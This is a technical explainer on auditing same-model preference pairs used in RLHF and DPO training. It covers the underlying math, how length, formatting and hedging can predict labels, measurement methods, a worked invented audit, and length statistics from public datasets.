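# Length, formatting and hedging shortcuts in preference pairs sampled from one model

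## What same-generator pairs are and what they leave in the data

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as better. The better response is called the chosen response and the other the rejected response. The labeller, which picks between them, can be a person, a language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which is trained on earlier pairs to give each response a numerical score. Developers train chat models on large numbers of these pairs so that the models learn to give the kind of answer people prefer.

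The label should record quality, but other features also predict it. Responses may win more often if they are longer, have more headings and bullet points, or hedge less (with wording such as "I think" or "it may be"). Such a feature is a shortcut if a model can learn it easily and it predicts the label without being what the label was meant to record. Length is harder to classify because a fuller answer is often both longer and better. Even if length predicts the label, that does not show that length should not count.

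One common precaution is to sample both responses from the same model, which gives a same-generator pair. This removes the difference in house style found in mixed-generator pairs, where the responses come from different models. However, two responses from one model to the same prompt will usually still differ in length and layout, and the labeller can react to those differences.

### What a model can learn from a pair

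Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of preference a logistic function of the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The reward difference is therefore the log-odds that the labeller picks $y_1$. A difference of 0 means a coin toss, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%. Training a reward model means choosing its parameters to minimise the average of

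$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the chosen and $y_l$ the rejected response.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows that if two reward functions differ only by a term that depends on the prompt, they imply the same preferences, so no number of pairs can tell them apart. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, one of which is length. The weight on length then appears in the loss only multiplied by the length gap, which is the chosen response's length minus the rejected one's. If both responses are 400 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), the pair carries no information about that weight, even if 400 tokens is far too long for the prompt. A neural reward model is not a weighted sum,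 so a shared feature can still change how much another feature counts, but any part of the score that both responses have in common still cancels.

The converse matters more to an auditor. Learning to use any feature whose difference within pairs matches the label across many of them will lower the loss, whether that feature is correctness or the use of bullet points.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the chat model on the pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the usual reinforcement-learning goal: maximise reward, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy for that goal (a policy is simply the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses) has a known form:

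$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$. The normalising term $Z(x)$ is intractable to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of the difference. What remains is the implicit reward,

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

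and the DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with the implicit reward put in:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger for pairs that the implicit reward currently misranks. Once a shortcut ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, that pair contributes little further gradient, so training does less to teach the model how else the two responses differ.

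### Same model, same checkpoint, same prompt

It helps to ask separately which model wrote the responses, which version of it, and from what prompt, because people often speak of "self-generated" or "on-policy" data as if these were one thing.

Public datasets differ in which models wrote the responses, and *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists several examples. A single 52-billion-parameter model wrote most of the harmlessness data in HH-RLHF, an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic. UltraFeedback takes the responses to each prompt from four models in a pool of 17. In Intel's orca_dpo_pairs, GPT-4 always supplies the chosen response and LLaMA-13B the rejected one, so the label is equivalent to which model wrote the response.

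On-policy pairs are a narrower class than same-generator pairs. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) define them as pairs from the model being trained or a recent checkpoint of it. As training continues, a pair stops being on-policy, but it is still same-generator. For example, most of the HH-RLHF harmlessness pairs are same-generator, but they are off-policy for anyone who trains a different model on them.

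The distinction affects how well training works. Tajwar and colleagues (2024) made an early general case for sampling from the current model in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. *CroCo* (2026) trained the model EuroLLM-9B with DPO on preference data from another model, aya-3B. The gains reached at most 1.7 points and were often zero, whereas training on EuroLLM's own responses had improved 10 of 14 settings. The advantage may depend on timing. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared orders of training and concluded that responses from other models help more at an early stage and the model's own responses help more later. Whether length or formatting predicts the label is a separate question, and pairs from a fresh checkpoint can have as strong a length dependence as pairs from an old one.

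Best-of-N selection and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also compare one model's responses to the same prompt, though not always in pairs. Best-of-N selection samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward; developers who want a pair can take the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, samples a group of responses from the current model and measures each one's reward against the group's mean and standard deviation. The signal is entirely relative to the other responses in the group, as Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward biased towards length will therefore favour the longer responses in each group, even though one model wrote them all.

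Two responses from one model can still differ systematically if their prompts differ, which is easy to overlook. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) give one model two versions of each prompt, for instance one that describes the coming reply as harmless and one that describes it as harmful. The reply to the "harmless" version automatically becomes the chosen response, and no labeller reads either reply, so the label coincides with the prompt version. If the "harmful" wording also happens to make the model terser, terseness predicts the label, just as house style does when the responses come from two models. Using similar wordings limits such stray differences but cannot exclude them. Yang and colleagues therefore kept the two wordings as similar as possible, and they advise that this is often worth more attention than a stronger contrast.

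Some indirect evidence suggests that responses written to special instructions are recognisable. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes some wrong answers made by instructing models to insert subtle factual errors. Reward models caught these more easily than errors that arose naturally. The instruction may have left a trace in the style, or the inserted errors may just have been more obvious. For an audit, it is safest to use the term "same-generator pair" only for two responses from one model to the same prompt, including the system prompt.

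### The part that sampling removes and the part that stays

Take any measurable feature $f$, such as length. For a given prompt each model has an average value of $f$, written $\mu$, and each response departs from it by some amount $\varepsilon$. The difference between a response from model A and one from model B is then

$$f(y_A) - f(y_B) = \underbrace{\big[\mu_A(x) - \mu_B(x)\big]}_{\text{between models}} + \underbrace{\big[\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B\big]}_{\text{within models}}$$

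If one model writes both responses, the between-model part is zero for every prompt, so only the within-model part remains. If the samples are independent, the variance of that part is twice the model's sampling variance.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much damage the between-model part can do. They studied datasets in which a larger model always supplies the chosen response and a smaller one the rejected response. Suppose a share $p_c$ of the larger model's responses show some feature, say bullet points, against a share $p_r$ of the smaller model's. Someone who guesses the label from that feature alone will be right with probability

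$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

With shares of 70% and 30%, that is 70% of the time. More data does not help, because the gap is a property of the two models. Shortcuts can also remain when the overall gap is zero. If one model uses more headings in mathematics and fewer in coding, the differences can cancel in the total, but each is still usable as a shortcut in its own domain. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on formatting marks alone, using a set of school mathematics problems. Its AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one) was 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another.

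When the same model writes both responses, the formula gives exactly one half. Such pairs can still contain a shortcut, because the formula assumes that the label follows from which model wrote the response. In a same-generator pair the label cannot follow from that, so a labeller has to compare the two texts and pick one. If the labeller tends to pick the longer text, the chosen responses are no longer a random draw from the model, and length predicts the label again.

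An example with invented numbers shows how much of the length shortcut can remain in same-generator pairs. Model A's responses average 200 tokens and model B's average 300. Lengths for each model are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 60 tokens. The labeller's log-odds of preferring a response rise by 0.005 for each token by which it is longer than the other, and nothing else affects the choice.

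| Invented example | Mixed-generator pairs (A against B) | Same-generator pairs (A against A, or B against B) |
|---|---|---|
| Average signed difference in length | 100 tokens | 0 |
| Standard deviation of that difference | about 85 tokens | about 85 tokens |
| Average absolute difference | about 110 tokens | about 68 tokens |
| Longer response wins | about 63% | about 58% |

The longer-wins rate, the share of pairs in which the longer response was chosen, falls from 63% in mixed pairs to 58% in same-generator pairs. A rate of 50% would mean that length alone predicts nothing, so sampling from one model removes 5 of the 13 points above chance. In mixed pairs, a learner can also use any trait that identifies B's responses as a cue, and because B wins about 62% of the time, that cue works about as well as length. It is absent from same-generator pairs, where both responses come from one model.

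The labeller is the same in both columns, so same-generator sampling changed the length differences within pairs but not how strongly the labeller responds to them. A model with more variable output would therefore undo the gain. With a standard deviation of 120 tokens instead of 60, same-generator pairs would have a longer-wins rate of about 65%, above that of the mixed pairs in the table. The example also doesn't show whether the 0.005 is a bias. The labeller may like padding, or each extra token may tend to add something useful.

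### Why developers use such pairs anyway

The labeller's own leanings are one reason to care about provenance. Malik and colleagues gave reward models responses from eight models to 977 prompts and ranked the scores within each prompt. Reward models placed the output of the model they were built on, or of its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models placed the same output. The lean persisted when the comparison held the training data fixed. In a mixed-generator pair it can tip the label towards a relative. In a same-generator pair both responses have the same origin, so a lean towards the origin as such adds equally to both scores and cancels. (A lean towards whatever is most typical of that model's style would not cancel, since one sample can be more typical than the other.)

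Language models that act as judges have a similar problem, but the direction of their bias is less predictable. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 of them and found a significant bias in 17; eight favoured their own output and nine marked it down. A developer who labels mixed pairs with such a judge cannot assume the bias goes in either direction.

Provenance also affects the later use of a reward model. Malik and colleagues trained the open model Tulu 3 8B SFT by reinforcement learning against 17 reward models. Those built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the best benchmark scores of the set, yet they left the policy at 54.5 to 56.4 points on its evaluation tasks, barely above its starting point of 54.1. Competent reward models from Tulu's own line, trained on matching prompts, brought it to about 60. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash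 Learning from Human Feedback*, offer a theoretical reason to expect some dependence of this kind: the best-fitting reward model depends on the policy that wrote the responses it learned from, even with unlimited data. (If preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the policy could produce every response, the dependence would vanish. Human preferences are unlikely to be so obliging.)

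Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of pair, training six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO. The source of the pairs hardly changed scores on general benchmarks, but it did affect safety. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model itself wrote the rejected ones, the trained Llama-3.1-8B gave fully harmful answers to 56% of 100 harmful test prompts, compared with 16% when it was trained on same-generator pairs. The training loss on the GPT-4o pairs fell to nearly zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses in those pairs almost perfectly. The chosen and rejected responses in same-generator pairs overlapped much more.

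That 40-point difference overstates the advantage of same-generator pairs, because a reward model labelled those pairs while nobody compared the texts in the GPT-4o pairs. A fairer comparison uses the same reward model to label responses from a pool of eleven models. The results are then 30% against 16% for Llama-3.1-8B, but the two Mistral models differ by only two or three points, which is too little to mean much on 100 prompts. Same-generator pairs still do better on all six models. The cause is less clear, since equalising average length or removing stray formatting in another set of mixed pairs did not make the resulting model meaningfully safer.

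Same-generator pairs also have a drawback. Yang and colleagues point out that two independent samples from one model are often very similar in quality, which makes the label noisy. In one of their examples, both replies help the user do something unethical, and the judging model still prefers one with a probability of 58%. Small quality differences also leave more room for shortcuts. In the invented example, 100 extra tokens add 0.5 to the log-odds. If the longer response is also clearly better, by 2 on the same scale, the extra tokens raise its chance of winning only from 88% to 92%. If the two responses are equally good, the same tokens raise it from 50% to 62%, and length is the only difference that affects the label.

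## How to measure whether surface features predict the labels

An auditor first estimates how accurately length, formatting and hedging alone predict the labels in the preference pairs, which is mostly a matter of counting. The auditor then has to judge the content of the responses to work out how much of that accuracy reflects a fault, because the longer response is sometimes better.

### Check where the responses came from

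Before measuring surface features, the auditor should confirm that both responses in each pair came from the same generator. This requires a record, for each response, of the model and checkpoint, the full prompt including the system prompt, and the sampling settings. The most important settings are temperature and top-p, which control how far sampling strays from the model's most likely words. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, sampled one set of responses at a temperature of 1.0 for diversity and another at 0.6 or 0.7 for evaluation. If someone later paired responses across the two sets, both responses in a pair would come from one model but might differ systematically in length or style.

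The record should also include why each response ended. A response that hit the token limit is very long and visibly unfinished, so labellers may mark it down mainly for being unfinished rather than for its length. Matrenok and colleagues dropped examples whose prompt and response together exceeded 2,048 tokens, and they describe a software bug that prevented some models from learning where to stop.

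Finally, the auditor needs to know how the two responses in each pair were chosen. Matrenok and colleagues built pairs from six samples per prompt in two ways, by taking the highest- and lowest-scoring samples and by drawing two at random and ranking them. If the scoring model favours longer responses, the first method will produce larger length gaps than the second. Pairs with no record of how they were chosen belong in a separate group, because their differences can't be interpreted.

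### Length gap and longer-wins rate

The mean length gap can hide a few enormous differences, so the median is worth reporting too. The longer-wins rate $\hat p$ ignores the size of the gap. Pairs of equal length have no longer response, so the auditor leaves them out and computes the rate over the remaining $n$ pairs. An approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

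When accuracy is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way for 1,000 pairs and 10 points for 100. The formula for this margin assumes that pairs are independent. If the dataset has several pairs per prompt, that assumption fails, and the auditor should estimate the margin by resampling whole prompts instead.

The 50% benchmark applies only to pairs. With five candidates, chance is 20%. *PIKA* (2025) reports that a reward model preferred the longest of five candidates for 30.8% of prompts, and takes this as a sign that length is not the dominant factor. That may well be right, but the longest candidate still won about one and a half times as often as it would by chance.

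Breaking the rate down by prompt type and gap size also helps. An overall rate of 50% could come from 60% on advice questions and 40% on coding questions, and a model can learn both patterns.

### Counting formatting and hedges

Formatting can be measured with crude counts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold text. Hedges are harder to count, because a word list will catch "may" when it gives permission ("you may enter") as well as when it expresses uncertainty ("it may rain"). Someone should read a sample of the matches before trusting the totals.

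Raw counts grow with length, so each feature needs a count per response and a rate per 100 words. In one of the medical advice datasets in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026), the chosen response was the politer of two sound answers. Chosen responses averaged 6.05 hedges against 4.43 in rejected ones, which is 37% more, but they were also longer, at 138.5 tokens against 107.2. Dividing the averages gives about 4.4 hedges per 100 tokens against 4.1, a difference of only 6%, so most of the difference in hedge counts came from length.

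Rates exaggerate formatting in short responses. One bold phrase in a 20-word answer gives a high formatting density, so the audit should include both raw counts and rates.

### The surface-only baseline

The next step combines the features. Write $\Delta L$ for the difference in length between the two responses, $\Delta F$ for the difference in formatting density and $\Delta H$ for the difference in hedges per 100 words. A logistic regression then predicts the label:

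$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\beta_L\,\Delta L + \beta_F\,\Delta F + \beta_H\,\Delta H\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward that depends only on surface features. It has no constant term, so swapping the two responses changes a probability of 70% to 30%, as it should. Datasets usually store the chosen response first, so a regression with a constant term would score 100% by always picking the first response.

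The surface-only baseline is this regression's accuracy on held-out pairs, whose prompts were not used in the fitting. Other accuracies can be compared with it. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that on WebGPT, a set of human-labelled answers to questions, a standard reward model reached 61.5% accuracy, while always picking the longer answer reached 55.7%. Similar accuracies don't prove that a reward model relies on length, since the model and the length rule could be right about different pairs. A better test is the reward model's accuracy on the pairs that the surface regression gets wrong. If that accuracy is well below 50%, the model has probably learned much the same rule as the regression.

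The individual coefficients are harder to interpret than the accuracy. If long responses nearly always have more headings, you can't tell from the data whether length or headings account for the accuracy, and the coefficients may change a lot from one sample to the next while the accuracy barely changes.

### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

When the labeller is a reward model, its scores hold more information than the labels, and it is natural to correlate them with length. Doing this over the whole dataset at once can give an answer with the wrong sign. Take two prompts with two responses each:

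| Invented example | Length (tokens) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, shorter response | 100 | 1.0 |
| Prompt A, longer response | 120 | 0.9 |
| Prompt B, shorter response | 400 | 3.0 |
| Prompt B, longer response | 420 | 2.9 |

The pooled correlation between length and reward, over all four rows, is 0.99. But for each prompt the longer response has the lower reward, so the within-prompt correlation is −1. The pooled correlation is high only because the responses to prompt B are long and have high rewards.

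Both responses in a same-generator pair answer the same prompt, so only the within-prompt figure is relevant. The Bradley-Terry loss also uses only within-prompt differences, because anything that depends on the prompt alone cancels out. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that these prompt-only terms don't cancel in an ordinary regression of reward on surface features. Adding 2 to every reward for prompt B changes the pooled coefficient without changing any preference. Subtracting each prompt's average length and average reward before fitting the regression removes the problem.

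With only two responses per prompt, the within-prompt correlation can only be +1 or −1. Leaving out ties, its average over many pairs is twice the longer-wins rate minus 1, so a rate of 62% corresponds to 0.24 and the correlation adds no information beyond that rate. It becomes useful with more responses per prompt. Singhal and colleagues drew eight for each prompt, computed the correlation between length and reward within each set, and averaged the results.

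Pooling can also understate a dependence. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, found a correlation of 0.18 between response length and the judges' sycophancy scores across 1,200 responses. Within categories of prompt, the correlation was as high as 0.55, and in one category it was −0.16. Categories are coarser than prompts, so even these figures pool responses to different prompts.

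### Scores that hold length fixed

Researchers have devised several scores meant to remove the effect of length from a comparison. These scores mostly compare models with each other or before and after training, so they complement the pair counts above but can't replace them.

Singhal and colleagues' non-length reward gain measures how much reward rises during training among responses of similar length. They sorted responses from before and after training into 20-token bins, calculated the rise in average reward within each bin, and averaged these rises, weighting each bin by its number of responses. Suppose that before training, 80 of 100 responses fall in a short bin with an average reward of 1.0 and 20 fall in a long bin with an average of 2.0. After training, 20 fall in the short bin and 80 in the long bin, and the averages are 1.1 and 2.1. The overall average rises by 0.7, from 1.2 to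 1.9, but the non-length gain is 0.1, so about 14% of the improvement remains when length is held roughly fixed. The method needs bins that contain responses from both before and after training. Singhal and colleagues found so little overlap on two of three datasets that they added a more cautiously trained model to the comparison. The bins also mix responses to different prompts, which carries the risks just described.

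Matrenok and colleagues avoid the mixing by normalising each prompt separately. They sample responses from a reference model and compute the mean and standard deviation of reward ($\mu_R$, $\sigma_R$) and of length ($\mu_L$, $\sigma_L$) for that prompt. Each response $y$ from the trained model then gets a normalised reward and a normalised length:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R(x,y)-\mu_R(x)}{\sigma_R(x)}, \qquad L_{\text{norm}} = \frac{L(y)-\mu_L(x)}{\sigma_L(x)}$$

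A straight line fitted to these values over the whole evaluation set has some slope $k$. The length-controlled reward subtracts the part that the line attributes to length and converts the result back to the original scale:

$$R_{\text{LC}}(x,y) = R(x,y) - k\,L_{\text{norm}}\,\sigma_R(x)$$

If the four responses in the table above were used as the reference set, $k$ would be −1. Both responses to prompt A would get 0.95, and both responses to prompt B would get 2.95. The difference between the prompts would remain, but the difference associated with length would disappear, whether or not it reflected a difference in quality.

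The length-controlled win rate applies the same thinking to contests between two models. It comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a language model compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\big(\Delta L/\mathrm{sd}(\Delta L)\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

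Here $m$ is the model under test, $b$ is the baseline and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh flattens out, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the win rate that the regression predicts at equal length.

The adjustment removes much, but not all, of the reward for verbosity. When Dubois and colleagues told one GPT-4 model to be concise, its raw win rate was 22.9% and its length-controlled rate was 41.9%. When they told it to be detailed, the rates were 64.3% and 51.6%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the estimate also needs both long and short responses from every model, and AlpacaEval does not check for this. If a model always writes far more than the baseline, the regression has to extrapolate its win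 rate at equal length from comparisons in which the lengths were far apart.

The length-controlled win rate is useless for auditing pairs sampled from one model. When one model writes both responses, the model and instruction terms are zero and only the length term remains. Length control sets that term to zero too, so the result is 50% for every dataset, however biased the labeller is.

### What a regression leaves open

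A baseline that uses only surface features could predict 65% of the labels because the labelers prefer long answers, or because the longer answers contain more correct content. A regression on surface features fits both cases equally well.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) give some reason to take the second case seriously in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They split the quality that a judge perceives into desirability, such as correctness and consistency, which does not depend on length, and "information mass", which tends to grow with it. When they pasted three copies of the same GPT-4 response together, adding length but no information, its win rate against the original fell below 50%. Responses to a prompt that asked for detail beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. So the GPT-4 judge did not choose on length alone. Tripled text is an easy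 case, though, and a judge that rejects it might still prefer responses with well-written padding.

The auditor can control for content by measuring it directly and repeating the analysis on pairs that match on it. For mathematics or code, the auditor can keep pairs in which both answers are correct or both are wrong. For open questions, graders can use a checklist of the points that a good answer should make. If the longer response still wins well over half of the matched pairs, differences in the measured content can't be the reason, but differences in unmeasured content could be. For example, a response may win because it includes a helpful example that isn't on the checklist, and the analysis would treat that example as padding.

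Matching also changes which pairs the auditor examines. Two wrong answers to a hard problem match on correctness, but the auditor can learn little from them about how the labeller treats good answers.

### Rewriting responses as a causal test

A more direct test is counterfactual rewriting, in which a language model expands or condenses a response without changing its meaning, and the same labeller then judges the new pair.

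Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, made several such rewrites of each response, aiming for the length of the other response in the pair. They used filler, repetition, simplification and paraphrase, and a separate classifier checked that the meaning survived. If more than half of the comparisons with rewritten versions reversed the original preference, they flagged the pair as length-biased. They flagged 47% of 49,861 pairs, but they had sampled only pairs in which the longer response was preferred, so this figure doesn't estimate the rate for the whole dataset. A reward model rescored the texts, so the reversals describe that model and not whoever originally labelled the data.

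A reversal can also occur because two responses have nearly equal scores, so almost any edit could change their order. The auditor can estimate how often this happens by paraphrasing some responses without changing their length and counting the resulting reversals.

A deeper weakness is that rewriting changes more than its target. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had told it to change. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore measures the effect of the intended change plus the effect of correcting typos. They solve this by rewriting twice. To test length, the rewriter would condense a long response and then expand the condensed version. The auditor would compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Since both have had their typos corrected, the effect of that correction cancels.

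The cancellation assumes that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their contribution to the reward simply adds to that of the target feature. Length may violate the first assumption, because expanding a text tends to add detail and condensing it tends to lose some. Reber and colleagues also warn that removing a feature from responses that have it can have a different effect from adding it to responses that lack it. It is worth testing both directions and having people check a sample of the rewrites for lost or added facts.

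### An audit of 1,000 invented pairs

A developer has 1,000 preference pairs labelled by a language model. Both responses in each pair are supposed to come from a single model, but the logs show that 40 pairs combine responses from two checkpoints. An auditor sets those aside and keeps the other 960.

Chosen responses average 262 words and rejected ones 235, a gap of 27 words (95% interval 21 to 33). In 10 pairs the lengths are equal. The longer response was chosen in 589 of the other 950 pairs, or 62% (59% to 65%), so length clearly predicts the label.

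Chosen responses average 10.5 formatting marks and rejected ones 9.4, but both average 4.0 per 100 words, so chosen responses have more marks only because they are longer. Chosen responses also hedge less, with 1.2 hedges per 100 words compared with 1.5 in rejected ones. The logistic regression reaches 64% accuracy on held-out prompts (61% to 67%). Length accounts for most of this accuracy and hedging for a little, while the formatting coefficient is indistinguishable from zero.

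Graders who have not seen the labels now score every response against a checklist of correct and relevant points:

| Content of the two responses | Pairs | Longer response chosen | Longer-wins rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer one better | 380 | 304 | 80% |
| Equal | 400 | 234 | 58.5% |
| Shorter one better | 170 | 51 | 30% |
| All | 950 | 589 | 62% |

The longer response is better in 380 pairs and the shorter one in 170. But the labeller also prefers the longer response in 58.5% of pairs with equal content (54% to 63%), which content, as the graders measured it, can't explain. The hedging difference shrinks to 0.1 per 100 words in pairs with equal content, with a margin of error of 0.15. The model seems to hedge more when its answers are worse, and the labeller marks down the worse answers.

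To test length directly, the auditor has each of 220 responses rewritten in a short and a long version. Readers discard 20 of these pairs because the rewriting added or removed a fact. The labeller prefers the long version in 116 of the remaining 200 pairs, or 58% (51% to 65%). This agrees with the figure for pairs of equal content, although the interval is wide.

The table can also be used to estimate roughly how often the longer response would win if the labeller had no preference for length but was otherwise identical. The longer response wins 80% of the pairs in which it is better and 30% of those in which it is worse, which are log-odds of 1.39 and −0.85. If better content adds $c$ to the log-odds and greater length adds $l$, then $c + l = 1.39$ and $-c + l = -0.85$, so $c$ is 1.12 and $l$ is 0.27. With $l$ set to zero, the longer response would win about 75% of the pairs in which it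 is better, 50% of the equal ones and 25% of those in which it is worse, for a total of 528 of the 950 pairs, or 56%.

These labels show a modest length shortcut and no sign of a formatting shortcut. The hedging difference probably reflects quality. The longer response wins 12 percentage points more often than chance, and about half of that excess comes from content. A correction should therefore aim for the longer response to win about 56% of the time, because forcing the rate down to 50% would teach the next model to undervalue fuller answers.

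## Evidence that longer responses still win

In most public preference datasets, the chosen response is longer on average than the rejected one, often by between a few percent and a third, but sometimes by much more. Most of these datasets mix responses from different models, so they are weak evidence about pairs sampled from one model. Better evidence comes from two human-labelled datasets in which one model wrote all or nearly all of the responses, and from experiments in which a reward model scores several responses from one model. In the larger of the two datasets, the human labels depend only slightly on length. Reward models range from almost no dependence on length to a very strong one.

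### Pairs labelled by people

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (HH) is close to a same-generator dataset. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that one early Claude model wrote both responses in each pair. It also mentions that Anthropic took the two responses from models saved at different points in training, so some HH pairs probably combine two checkpoints.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports that chosen responses in HH average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, with medians of 57 and 51. The 3.9-token gap between the means is much smaller than the standard deviation, which is about 74 tokens in each group. If lengths were normally distributed and independent within each pair, the longer response would be chosen in 51% to 52% of pairs. Real lengths are skewed, so this is a rough estimate, but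 always picking the longer response would probably do little better than chance.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports an apparently even smaller difference in the same dataset, 956 characters against 940, or 1.7%. Oprea and Bâra seem to have counted the whole conversation leading up to the response, which both members of a pair share. An 80-token response has only 300 to 400 characters, and the samples they print from the dataset are full dialogues. Subtracting one average from the other removes the shared text and leaves 16 characters, or about 4 tokens, which agrees with the figure from Park and colleagues. This difference is about 5% of the length of the response alone, three times the 1.7% calculated from the full averages.

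Dong and colleagues give a larger gap for HH, with chosen responses averaging 82.2 tokens and rejected ones 73.6. The choice of pairs probably explains the difference, since a different tokenizer would scale both lengths by about the same factor. Their table covers 115,396 HH pairs, whereas Oprea and Bâra count about 169,000 in the full dataset. If the figures from Park and colleagues describe the full dataset, rejected responses in the missing third must be longer than chosen ones by roughly 6 tokens on average. Pairs about harmlessness would fit this pattern, since a short refusal is often the safer answer.

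In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, the chosen responses are also shorter on average than the rejected ones (70.4 tokens versus 74.6). Several open-source chatbots wrote the responses, so the difference in length could come from differences between the chatbots as well as from the labels.

HelpSteer is a cleaner case of same-generator data, because a single in-house model wrote up to four responses to each prompt. People then rated every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Dong and colleagues built 37,131 pairs from these ratings. The chosen responses average 116.4 tokens and the rejected ones 89.3, a difference of 30%. This is the largest gap among the human-labelled datasets in the table below, and differences between models can't explain it. How much of the gap is a flaw in the data depends on which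 ratings decided the winner. If verbosity or complexity counted towards the total, longer responses would win partly because the scoring rewarded length or complexity. If only helpfulness counted, the gap would show that raters tended to score longer responses higher, though those responses might also have been more helpful.

| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Labeller | Chosen (tokens) | Rejected (tokens) | Difference |
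|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, from Park and colleagues | One model, some pairs probably across checkpoints | People | 79.6 | 75.7 | +5% |
| HH, from Dong and colleagues | As above | People | 82.2 | 73.6 | +12% |
| HelpSteer | One model | People | 116.4 | 89.3 | +30% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Open-source chatbots | People | 70.4 | 74.6 | −6% |
| UltraFeedback | Four models for each prompt | GPT-4 | 279.5 | 211.1 | +32% |

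Singhal and colleagues found that the longer answer wins in 55.7% of WebGPT's human-labelled comparisons. With about 19,600 pairs, this can't be chance. But the rate does not separate same-model pairs from mixed-model pairs, so it is weaker evidence about same-generator data than HelpSteer's gap.

Even a slight dependence on length in the labels can affect a model trained on them. Oprea and Bâra found that giving a reward model the response length as an input raised its accuracy on HH from 72% to 75%. (A toxicity score helped more, raising it to 78%.) In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on HH and used it to score 4,000 responses from a chat model. Longer responses tended to get higher scores, but the comparison pooled responses across prompts, so differences between prompts may account for some of the trend.

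### Why machine labels can look more biased than human ones

People don't always make the same choice between two nearly equal responses, but a reward model used as a labeller always picks the one with the higher score. This makes its labels more consistent, but it can also turn a weak preference for longer responses into a strong pattern in the labels.

A reward model can pick the longer response more often than the labeller it learned from, even when both give length the same weight. The invented labeller in the opening section had a slight preference for length, which produced a longer-wins rate of 58% in same-generator pairs. A reward model that learned this preference perfectly would score every longer response slightly higher, so if it labelled new pairs, the longer response would win 100% of the time. Real rewards depend on many other features, so the effect is usually smaller, but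 a longer-wins rate from a reward model is not directly comparable with one from people.

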